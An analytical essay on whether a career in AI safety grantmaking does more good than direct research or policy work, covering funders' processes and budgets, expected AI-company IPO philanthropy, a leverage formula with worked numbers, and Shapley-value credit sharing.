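# Grantmaking or direct work: which career does more for AI safety

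## What AI safety grantmakers and direct workers do

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including catastrophe. Some people in the field work at AI companies, which pay them out of revenue and investment. Many others depend on philanthropic donors. A small number of specialists, called grantmakers (or program officers or grant investigators at some funders), find, investigate and recommend grants on the donors' behalf. Direct work is the field's research, engineering, policy, advocacy and management, whoever pays for it.

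*Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, is the fullest public description of the grantmaker's job. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest AI safety funder, where the review's author used to work. The review discloses both ties. Most other people who have published a case for grantmaking also work for a funder or take a funder's money. They know what the job involves from day to day, but their claims about how much good it does need more checking.

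### One grant, from first contact to renewal

Suppose two researchers want to leave an AI company and start a nonprofit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The steps in this example are the ones grantmakers describe. The researchers may apply to a funder, perhaps in answer to a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes the work a funder wants to pay for. A single RFP can bring in 500 projects. Or a grantmaker may meet one of the researchers at a conference, or read one of their papers and write to ask what they would do with a million dollars.

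The grantmaker then investigates how much good the project would do if a capable team carried it out, and whether the applicants are such a team. Funders in some other areas of philanthropy rely on cost-effectiveness calculations for the first question, but 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Rough arithmetic still helps with parts of the problem, such as estimating how many people will come to a conference or how likely Congress is to pass a bill. One grantmaker said he looks for whatever information might make him say no the fastest, so that weak applicants get a quick answer and he can spend his time on the strong ones.

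Much of the information comes from the applicants, who have a reason to present themselves favorably. So the grantmaker also asks people who have worked closely with them, and neutral experts who can judge their output. Sometimes the answers are awkward. The review gives an example, blended from a few real cases, in which an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get along with their new team. The grantmaker then has to decide whether this should still count against the proposal and, if they fund it, how to monitor the situation.

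Grantmakers can change a proposal while they assess it. Julian Hazell spent two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient's AI governance and policy team before he moved to the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder, in 2026. He says a grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one part of the work and shrinks another, lengthen or shorten the grant, suggest a hire the applicants had not considered, or push them towards a bigger plan.

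The grantmaker then writes a recommendation. At most funders, senior staff have to approve it but don't have time to repeat the investigation, so the grantmaker has to explain which considerations the decision depends on and how strong the evidence is for each. In some jobs the recommendation goes straight to the donor, who typically knows less about the field than a senior colleague and cares more about whether the grant is exciting. Donors can also rule out causes. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, has stopped funding some that Coefficient used to support.

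Funders have been trying to approve grants faster. In *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it changed its approval process for a large technical safety request for proposals in 2025 so that the team could move faster. Other teams there were considering similar changes.

If the funder says yes, it can give our two researchers unrestricted money, pay for only part of their plan, or guarantee more money if they reach certain milestones. It can even fund them to do a different project. It then checks in with them, perhaps once a year or every other week, and gives advice in between.

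As a grant runs out, the grantmaker decides whether to renew it. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantees who were shocked to lose their funding because the grantmaker had tried but failed to make clear that they were doing poorly. Other grantees grow far beyond their first grant. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to some students with ties to a Stanford research initiative for a side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

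### Passive and active grantmaking

The two researchers above had their own idea and sought funding for it. Judging proposals that applicants send in is called passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to run it.

Hazell's work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a fairly mild example. While at Coefficient, he noticed that fellowships had a strong record in AI safety, and he thought IAPS, which then focused on research, was well placed to run one on practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered the idea, and his suggestion and the accompanying grant led it to act. Another grantmaker travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation.

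The line between the two modes is blurry. In a request for proposals (RFP), the funder chooses the problem and applicants propose solutions, so a grantmaker who writes a good RFP has already shaped many of the proposals that arrive. Active grantmaking also requires opinions that a grantmaker can avoid forming when only reviewing incoming proposals: which dangers matter most, whether American policy or information security has the bigger gap, which organisations are good, and what is holding them back.

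Berger wrote in the Coefficient Giving letter that helping to create a new organisation initially takes far more labour per dollar than adding money to an existing one, and that both need the same scarce staff time. He expects the effort to lead later to organisations that can absorb much larger grants.

Grantmakers do more than make grants. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient advising grantees on strategy, writing memos on what his team or the wider field should prioritise, introducing people who might work together, and hiring, training and managing other grantmakers. He adds that colleagues may have split their time very differently. Interviews in the 80,000 Hours review give similar examples. Alex Lawsen, a senior program officer at Coefficient, has headhunted board members for grantees. One grantmaker helped a first-time chief executive find a performance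 coach, and another set up media training for a researcher whose work had begun to interest journalists. If this help matters as much as grantmakers think, counting only the dollars they direct leaves out part of their effect.

### Direct work

Direct work is a wider category. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems follow their users' intentions, try to understand what happens inside models, and test what models can do and whether they behave safely. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR do related work, as do university groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere. Governments in the US, the UK and other countries have set up AI safety institutes. Some researchers work independently, often starting in a training programme such as MATS and then applying for small grants.

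Policy workers study possible rules for AI, advise officials and run campaigns. One campaign with philanthropic support helped stop a moratorium on state-level AI regulation in the US. Founders start the organisations where many other direct workers are employed, and spend their days hiring, fundraising and planning.

Funding sources for safety research vary by employer. A safety researcher at a large AI company can work without any grantmaker's approval, but most researchers at nonprofits cannot. The survey *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that most of the academic safety groups it names also relied on the philanthropic funders that support nonprofits.

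Redwood shows how grantmaking and direct work combine. Coefficient helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, and that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient's grantmakers and the Redwood staff who did the analysis may both deserve some credit, and much of the argument over the two careers is about how to divide it.

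### How much money, and how many grantmakers

According to 80,000 Hours, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. The figure comes from an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes it as total spending on the field, which is not quite the same as donations, but the figure is adequate as an order of magnitude.

By 2023 Open Philanthropy was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund perhaps $4.3 million. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants suit individuals and small groups.

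Coefficient's giving to AI safety then rose to over $400 million in 2025, and it planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient shared the 2025 figure privately with 80,000 Hours, so outsiders cannot check it against a published total. Its published figures are consistent with a steep rise, with its technical safety team going from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because he would prioritize longer-term growth if the two conflicted. By September, though, Smith reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, about double the year before.

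Very few people handle this money. In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles are included. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, so it could easily be wrong, but the profession would still be tiny unless the true number were several times higher.

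Coefficient is the funder that most people in AI safety will have dealt with. Other employers of grantmakers include the Astralis Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures, the Future of Life Foundation, the Long-Term Future Fund, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers some part-time grantmaking work.

### The money expected from AI companies

Much of the recent interest in grantmaking careers comes from a May 2026 forecast by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10% of that each year, they would spend $37 billion, the bottom of the $37–100 billion annual range that 80,000 Hours quotes. The forecast covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, but 1% of $37 billion would still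 be $370 million, nearly what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

One of the two listings has now happened. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. Four days later the price was $87.64, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examined what that meant for charity.

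Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company's shares, worth about $74 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic has given no timetable for distributing them. About half of the staff have pledged stock through a donation programme, worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company would match it with roughly $53 billion more. The seven co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price. But the company's filing calls those promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

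OpenAI is further behind. It has moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and investors have shown less interest than it expected. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is already the richest charity in the United States on paper. The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its assets, compared with 10% in Ransohoff's model. The pace has since picked up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the foundation's new commitments over the past eight months at $1 billion, with hundreds of millions already paid out, but $1 billion is still well under 1% of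 the stake.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI Resilience" as one of three initial programmes, beside one on life sciences and curing diseases. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had said its fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money to "specific populations", and would not pay for lobbying or political giving, but had said little else about causes or recipients. Employees may be a more likely source of safety funding, since hundreds of people at the two companies worry about AI safety. Many at Anthropic cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Shares that they put into donor-advised funds, which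 have no annual payout requirement, could stay there for years.

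## The leverage argument and its premises

The leverage argument for grantmaking is that a grantmaker who recommends $20 million in grants in a year can pay for dozens of researchers, while a researcher contributes about one year of research. Leverage here means the effect a person has through resources they direct but don't own or produce. Hazell suggests that people choosing a career estimate what they could make happen with $10 million to $30 million and a year to vet founders and design programmes, subtract what would have happened anyway, and compare the result with what they would produce alone. He adds that the answer isn't always obvious.

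The argument needs six premises:

1. A grantmaker decides where millions of dollars go each year.
2. The money pays for many years of other people's work.
3. Those people do useful safety work, and would otherwise have done something less useful.
4. Without this particular grantmaker, the work would not have happened, or would have happened later or in a worse form.
5. The grantmaker may count the whole difference as their own effect.
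6. A person in direct work adds about one person's work a year, minus whatever a replacement would have done.

So the grantmaker does more good.

The sixth premise is unfair to some direct workers. A founder who builds an organisation of 30 people also directs other people's work, and so does a research manager. Hazell himself thinks founding and scaling ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. The argument is strongest when grantmaking is compared with an individual job, such as a researcher's post at a think tank.

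### What 80,000 Hours counted as the impact

80,000 Hours has recommended grantmaking in three career reviews, with a different main reason each time.

80,000 Hours published the first, Roman Duda's *Foundation grantmaker*, in July 2015. It covered foundations in general and drew on four interviews with grantmakers and on Kerry Vaughan's three years at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Duda reported that each program officer at a major foundation oversaw about $10 million. He argued that an officer who was unusually well suited to the job, or who respected evidence more than other people, might send money to better projects than would otherwise have received it. On this account, the benefit comes from better choices, because the foundation gives away the $10 million whoever holds the post. Duda thought even a small improvement could matter on a budget of that size.

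The later general review, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking*, is undated but was edited after Coefficient took its present name. It estimates that a grantmaker at a large foundation might oversee $5–40 million a year, and that making $10 million a year 10% more effective is worth about as much as donating $1 million yourself. Its main argument, though, is about vetting. A randomly chosen new project has little expected impact because it might help or do harm, and some donors hold back money because too few projects have been vetted. More grantmakers could therefore increase the total given as well as improve how it is spent, if they get good projects started before those donors lose interest.

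By August 2026, the argument's emphasis had shifted to money that would otherwise go unspent. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, as writing that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year.

The value of a grantmaker's work depends heavily on what would otherwise have happened to the money. In the first two reviews' example of a grantmaker making better choices, moving $10 million is worth perhaps $1 million in donations, because another competent person would otherwise have spent the same $10 million. If the money would otherwise have sat unspent for a year, the grantmaker's contribution is the value that the delay would have lost, which could be anything from very little to nearly the whole $10 million.

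The 2026 review also makes claims about grantmaking as a whole, such as that AI safety would be a fraction of its current size without it. That is plausible, but one person's career choice adds or removes only one grantmaker. The review also mentions Coefficient's target of a 2,000-fold social return, meaning that each dollar should help people 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient uses that target only for global health and wellbeing. 80,000 Hours reasons that Coefficient wouldn't make AI safety grants if it thought they were much less valuable. Making the grants is evidence of Coefficient's confidence in them but doesn't measure their effects.

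Coefficient has a large financial connection to this advice. It once employed the 2026 review's author, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, it had given over £20 million of the roughly £45 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026. Muehlhauser's remark comes from a post recruiting for Coefficient's AI teams. Recruiters can see the accounts, so their figures for dollars moved are probably sound, but even they can only guess what would have happened without the hire.

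### How much money one grantmaker moves

Published figures for how much money a single grantmaker moves range from a few million dollars a year to more than $100 million. Muehlhauser told applicants that they would likely move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advert, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, grantmakers move an average of more than $10 million a year, and many move far more in their first year, for example over $50 million. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, wrote in late 2025 that the team had three grant investigators and would make over $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator.

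One reason for the spread is that the figures cover different people. The advert's average takes in Coefficient's whole division for global catastrophic risks, which includes biosecurity and a team that builds up the field's workforce. Muehlhauser and Mendel were describing AI teams with large budgets. (Muehlhauser's team also moved over $140 million in 2025, so the two teams are easy to confuse.)

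Budgets have also grown faster than staff numbers could. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the second half of 2026, puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2025 figure is lower than the "over $400 million" that Coefficient privately reported to 80,000 Hours, perhaps because the two figures cover different teams.

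A few very large grants can dominate a grantmaker's total. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than Mendel expected his whole team to grant in 2025. Mendel and a colleague, Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Muehlhauser and Catherine Brewer recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Either the Redwood or the Epoch grant would put a grantmaker past $30 million for the year if the whole sum counted at once. If both recommenders counted the grant in full, their totals would add up to more than Coefficient gave.

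Hazell's figure of $10 million to $30 million is roughly consistent with the size of the profession. If his 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers direct $1 billion in total in 2026, they average $17 million to $33 million each. But the leverage argument depends on how much less money would be granted if one of them left, which an average doesn't measure.

80,000 Hours concedes that a junior grantmaker outside Coefficient probably won't move $30 million, but says that a few million can still fund dozens of people for multiple years. The cost per person has to be low for that to work. If $3 million supports 24 people for two years, that is $62,500 per person per year, which might cover an independent researcher's stipend. Coefficient is encouraging its strongest grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, so each dollar may pay for less of a person's time than it used to.

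### Putting numbers on the premises

A simple formula combines the premises:

**value = (money moved ÷ cost per person-year) × q × s × c × d × u**

The division gives the number of years of work that the grants pay for. The five other terms are fractions that discount it:

- **q** is the quality of the funded people's work relative to yours, if you did direct work instead.
- **s** is the share of their work that is new to the field, because they would otherwise have done something outside it.
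- **c** is the share of the grants that no other funder would have paid for.
- **d** is the share of the value that would disappear if your funder spent the dollars later or on something else.
- **u** is the chance that your post would have stayed empty without you.

The result is measured in years of your own direct work. Someone in a direct job who is 30% replaceable scores 0.7, because the field would recover 30% of their contribution without them.

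Suppose a grantmaker moves $20 million a year and each person-year costs $250,000, including overheads. The grants then pay for 80 person-years. In a favourable case, q is 0.5, s is 0.7, c is 0.5, d is 0.4 and u is 0.5. Their product is 0.035, so the grantmaker's score is 80 × 0.035 = 2.8, four times the score for direct work. In an unfavourable case, q is 0.3, s is 0.3, c is 0.2, d is 0.1 and u is 0.3. Their product is 0.00054, so the score is about 0.04, a sixteenth of the score for direct work.

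None of these fractions comes from data. A thoughtful person could believe either set, yet one result is about 65 times the other. The amount of money matters less than that:

| Money moved in a year | Person-years | Favourable case | Unfavourable case | Size of each fraction for a tie with direct work, if all five are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 12 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| $10 million | 40 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
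| $20 million | 80 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| $50 million | 200 | 7.0 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| $100 million | 400 | 14 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At $3 million, even the favourable case falls short of 0.7, so a job at a small funder needs better fractions to beat direct work. Its fractions may be better if small funders find projects that nobody else is looking at. The unfavourable case falls short even at $100 million a year.

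The term q depends on the reader as much as on the grantees. A researcher who is far better than the people they could fund should set q low, while someone whose own research would be mediocre might set it above 1. Two people offered the same grantmaking job can therefore get different answers even if they agree on everything else.

The terms c, d and u cover three different ways in which the money "would have gone out anyway". Another funder might have paid for the project (c), the same funder might have spent the dollars next year or on a different project (d), or someone else might have taken the job and made similar grants this year (u). A sceptic with only one of these in mind could easily lower all three terms, counting the same doubt two or three times.

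Multiplying averages can also mislead when the fractions are correlated. The projects that no other funder will support may include many that other funders rejected for good reasons. In that case, the grants with the highest c have the lowest q, and the formula overstates the total.

A few excellent grants push the other way. In *some things i noticed while larping as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) advises new grantmakers to look for projects far above their bar, the lowest value per dollar they would fund. Suppose a grantmaker finds a project worth ten times the bar and gets it $1 million that would otherwise have gone to a project right at the bar. The gain is equivalent to spending another $9 million at the bar. The same switch to a project at 1.5 times the bar gains the equivalent of only $500,000, an eighteenth as much. If grants really vary this much, a grantmaker's effect may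 depend on one or two finds a year, and a typical q for the rest hardly matters. Stein-Perlman warns that many of the post's points come from reasoning in advance, not from experience.

The formula omits the value of advice, such as Hazell's suggestion that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy run a fellowship. Advice can improve work that another funder would have paid for, so it can have value even where c is zero.

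The leverage argument also doesn't obviously account for harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or low-quality research that discredited a promising approach. Such grants have a negative q. Direct workers can do damage too, but a grantmaker's bad strategy can do more because it shapes 80 person-years of work.

The formula also omits the benefit of a grantmaker being better than the person who would otherwise have had the job, which was the main benefit in Duda's review. The general review uses a 10% improvement, which 80,000 Hours calls "often achievable" without citing a measurement. On $20 million, that is equivalent to 8 person-years. This gain needs the same discounts for q, s and c, and must also be multiplied by 1 − u, the probability that someone else would have filled the post. The delay term drops out because the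 replacement would have spent the money at the same time. The gain adds 0.7 in the favourable case and 0.1 in the unfavourable one, bringing the totals to 3.5 and about 0.14. The unfavourable estimate more than triples, but direct work still wins by a factor of five in that case.

### Does the grantmaker control the money?

According to Duda, the president and board of a typical foundation choose the causes, program directors usually choose the kinds of intervention, and program officers pick nonprofits within them, usually subject to the board's approval. An officer with a $10 million budget might therefore have a fairly narrow choice of what to fund. Duda thought that some of the biggest opportunities for improvement might lie in the choice of cause, where even fairly senior staff had little freedom.

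AI safety grantmakers have already got past that obstacle if they think AI safety is the right cause, but they still can't award grants themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that its staff recommend grants and that several legal entities, including the Good Ventures Foundation, award them. Some of Coefficient's funds ask senior staff to approve an early write-up before an investigator goes further, while others do this only for especially large or complex grants.

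Approvals have become lighter, and by the second half of 2026 a typical grant from Coefficient's AI and biosecurity teams needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A grantmaker can have a lot of influence without having the final say, because approvers depend on the grantmaker's investigation. They depend on it even for grants that look like easy decisions, which Hazell says may be obvious only to someone who has spent months on a narrow area.

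A grantmaker's influence over where money goes also depends on rank. According to Coefficient's job advert, a senior program associate investigates opportunities and develops ideas for grants, while a program officer is responsible for a significant part of the team's strategy. A new associate who handles $30 million in renewals may have less influence than a program officer who spends half the year designing a $5 million programme.

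Donors limit what grantmakers can fund. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", smaller areas of work within its main causes, and would by default stop expanding into new causes in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures wrote that it had made the decision itself, without Coefficient's staff. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

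One area Good Ventures declined to fund was research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Coefficient's staff had wanted to explore. By October 2025 it had become open to that work again, and to a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy. Before then, a grantmaker who thought the most neglected AI policy work was on the political right would have had less freedom to fund it.

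These restrictions affect a small share of the dollars but may affect a larger share of the value, because the unusual ideas that only one grantmaker would have had are also the most likely to fall outside a donor's preferences. A grantmaker can sometimes take an idea to another donor. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before.

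"Money moved" is therefore too high a starting figure for the formula, which should include only money whose destination depended on the grantmaker's judgement. If the team's leaders had already decided to renew a large grant, the person who wrote up the renewal directed very little of that money.

### Who can claim the effect of a grant?

Suppose a safety project does 100 units of good, but would have done none if its donor, grantmaker, founder or researcher had been missing. A person's marginal contribution is the value of what happens with them minus the value of what would have happened without them. Without the grantmaker, all 100 units would be lost, so the grantmaker's marginal contribution is 100. The same is true of each of the other three, so the four contributions add up to 400, even though the project did only 100 units of good.

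*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives a version with prices. Saving a life needs a charity to do the work, an evaluator to research the charity, a philosopher to popularise it, and a donor to give $5,000. If each of the four spends $5,000, each can truthfully report that it saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000.

The grantmaker and the people who carry out the project can both claim the same gain without contradiction, because each claim compares the real world with a different imaginary one. Stein-Perlman accepts this in the example of the $9 million gain, since "counterfactuals don't sum to the total". The error is to add the claims together, or to compare one person's full marginal contribution with another person's share.

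The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, divides a project's total value among its participants. Each person's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the project with four necessary people, nothing happens until the last one joins, so that person adds all 100 units. Each person comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so each gets 25 units. The shares always add up to the total, people who contribute in the same way get the same amount, and a person who never makes a difference gets nothing.

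Sempere also applies the method to leverage. A malaria charity commits $1 million to a bednet programme, which draws in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The charity's marginal contribution is $1.2 million, which is its own $1 million plus the $200,000 by which it improved the foundation's spending. The foundation's marginal contribution is $400,000. The two contributions add up to $1.6 million, but the programme is worth $1.4 million. The Shapley values are $1.1 million for the charity and $300,000 for the foundation, so the charity gets credit for half of the improvement it caused.

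If a grantmaker advises a donor who would otherwise have spent $20 million half as well, the grantmaker's marginal contribution is worth $10 million and their Shapley value is $5 million. The donor gets credit for the other $15 million.

The two measures also give different results for hiring. Suppose three equally qualified people with nothing else to do apply for a job that produces 100 units of good. Each applicant has a marginal contribution of zero, since another would take the job. Sempere calculates a Shapley value of 75 for the employer and 8.33 for each applicant. With only one qualified applicant, the employer and the applicant each have a Shapley value of 50 and a marginal contribution of 100.

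Marginal contribution is the better guide for one person choosing a job while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. A forum comment, *I think in this case counterfactuals are more useful than Shapley values*, shows how sharing credit can go wrong. A donor with $5,000 can fund either a project that saves three lives, which another donor is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or a project that saves one life and has no other funder. A naive Shapley calculation favours the first project because it gives the donor half the credit for three lives, even though giving to the second saves more lives.

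A comparison with the world without the grantmaker has to include what everyone else would have done in that world. Another funder might have stepped in, and the researcher might have taken a different safety job. The terms c, d, u and s in the formula are rough attempts to allow for this, so also dividing the result by four would count some of the same facts against the grantmaker twice.

Choosing by marginal contribution can lead to less total good when many people do it without coordinating. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each run a small project worth 10 units, for a total of 200, or can all join one project that needs all of them and is worth 100. If the others join, each person sees a choice between contributing 10 and contributing 100, so all twenty may join and produce half as much good. Donors, grantmakers, founders and researchers could make the same mistake with an elaborate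 new organisation if each counts its whole value as a reason to take part and ignores what the others gave up.

Sharing the credit also weakens the grantmaker's case less than it seems to. A researcher at a grant-funded nonprofit depends on a donor, a grantmaker and a founder too, so if the grantmaker's 2.8 is divided by four, the researcher's 0.7 should be as well. The grantmaker then keeps a four-to-one lead, whereas dividing only the grantmaker's figure makes the two look equal. The comparison with a safety researcher at an AI company is harder, because that researcher shares the credit with an employer and colleagues but doesn't need a donor or a grantmaker.

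## Whether the grants would have happened anyway

If a grantmaker never gets round to a proposal, one of four things happens to the project:

- A colleague at the same funder picks it up and recommends the grant.
- Another funder pays for it.
- Someone funds it later.
- Nobody funds it, and it never happens.

When a colleague or another funder steps in, the project loses nothing. But the colleague then has less time for other proposals, and the other funder has less money for them, so the loss falls on the proposals they drop.

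### Obvious grants and marginal grants

Suppose four grantmakers can together handle 40 worthwhile proposals a year, and one leaves. The other three can still handle 30. If they can roughly tell which proposals are strongest, they will choose the best 30, including the obvious ones their colleague would have taken. Even if the colleague who left wrote up the best grant of the year, their work affected only whether the weakest ten were funded. Those ten are marginal grants, the first to be dropped when capacity or money shrinks.

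The value of the ten depends on why the funder can't make more grants. If it has run out of money, its marginal grants are barely better than the next best use of the money, so swapping one for another changes little. The Long-Term Future Fund was in this position in 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who ran the fund, reported that it had raised its bar when money became scarcer, and that the new bar would have excluded 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. They had also put on hold about 40% of the grants that still met the new bar, none of which an extra grantmaker could have paid for.

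If the funder has run out of staff time, the ten dropped proposals may be far above the funding bar, and the money goes unspent. Coefficient's grantmakers say they are in this situation, and the case for joining them depends heavily on whether they are right.

Whether another funder steps in probably depends on the size of the grant. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of public figures and best guesses, Coefficient directed about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million from Macroscopic Ventures. A researcher who needs $50,000 can try several small funders, but an organisation that needed $20 million in 2025 had few options besides Coefficient. That may be changing, since the bulletin's rough estimates for 2026 include $350 million from Longview and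 $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation.

Other funders sometimes act first. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had been paying for some of that research in the meantime.

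### Proposals that grantmakers create

The example of the 40 proposals assumes that all 40 would have arrived anyway. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, says this is a misconception about the job. He spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing requests for proposals, pitching research ideas to promising people, and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. If he left, his colleagues couldn't just take over his best grants, because some of the proposals would not exist.

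As some evidence, he says his team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and the team thinks the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If new grantmakers only added marginal grants, the average should have fallen. But the team was judging its own work. There was also a large request for proposals and a quicker approval process that year, and Berger thinks AI models had become good enough to make safety experiments more tractable. Some of the growth might therefore have happened with fewer new staff.

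A colleague commented on Mendel's post that, without Mendel, Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and in theory. The colleague knew those areas less well, so would have attracted weaker proposals, taken longer to assess them, and been less comfortable defending unusual ones. On this account, a new grantmaker often takes on an area that nobody on the team was covering. That is a good reason to doubt that colleagues can always make up for a missing grantmaker, though it applies less to a generalist who joins a team of generalists.

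Berger makes a similar point in the Coefficient Giving letter. He writes that many of the funder's best grants were far above its bar once they existed, but someone first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation. A team that had lost a member might well have dropped the search for a founder, because there was no excellent proposal yet, only an idea that would take months of work.

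### Theorem, MATS and a seed grant

Mendel's main example began when Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel spoke to Gross a few times and encouraged him to make bigger plans. Those conversations, which also involved Rajashree Agrawal, led to a $1 million grant for Gross and Agrawal to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. They founded Theorem, which Mendel says was the first company in its field to get into the startup programme Y Combinator.

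The best evidence that Mendel made a difference is that Gross originally asked for $10,000, a hundredth of what he eventually got. A grantmaker who only judged incoming requests would have approved or refused that amount. According to Mendel, Gross and Agrawal also say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Founders have reasons to give a funder generous credit, but their account fits the order of events.

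It's less clear that the world would have lacked Theorem's technology. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that the company had four employees and had just raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, and that numerous startups and research labs were also combining AI with formal verification. Gross had an MIT doctorate on verified cryptography code that now helps protect much of the internet's traffic, so investors might have backed him eventually anyway. Mendel probably changed what two people did with their careers and brought forward some useful tools by an unknown amount.

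MATS is the most famous success. Berger, who discloses that his wife now works there, traces it to Coefficient's $250,000 grant to a student project in 2019. Several decisions came between that project and today's MATS. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, later recommended $195,000 for a two-month programme under the MATS name. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records another $1,008,127 for the second cohort.

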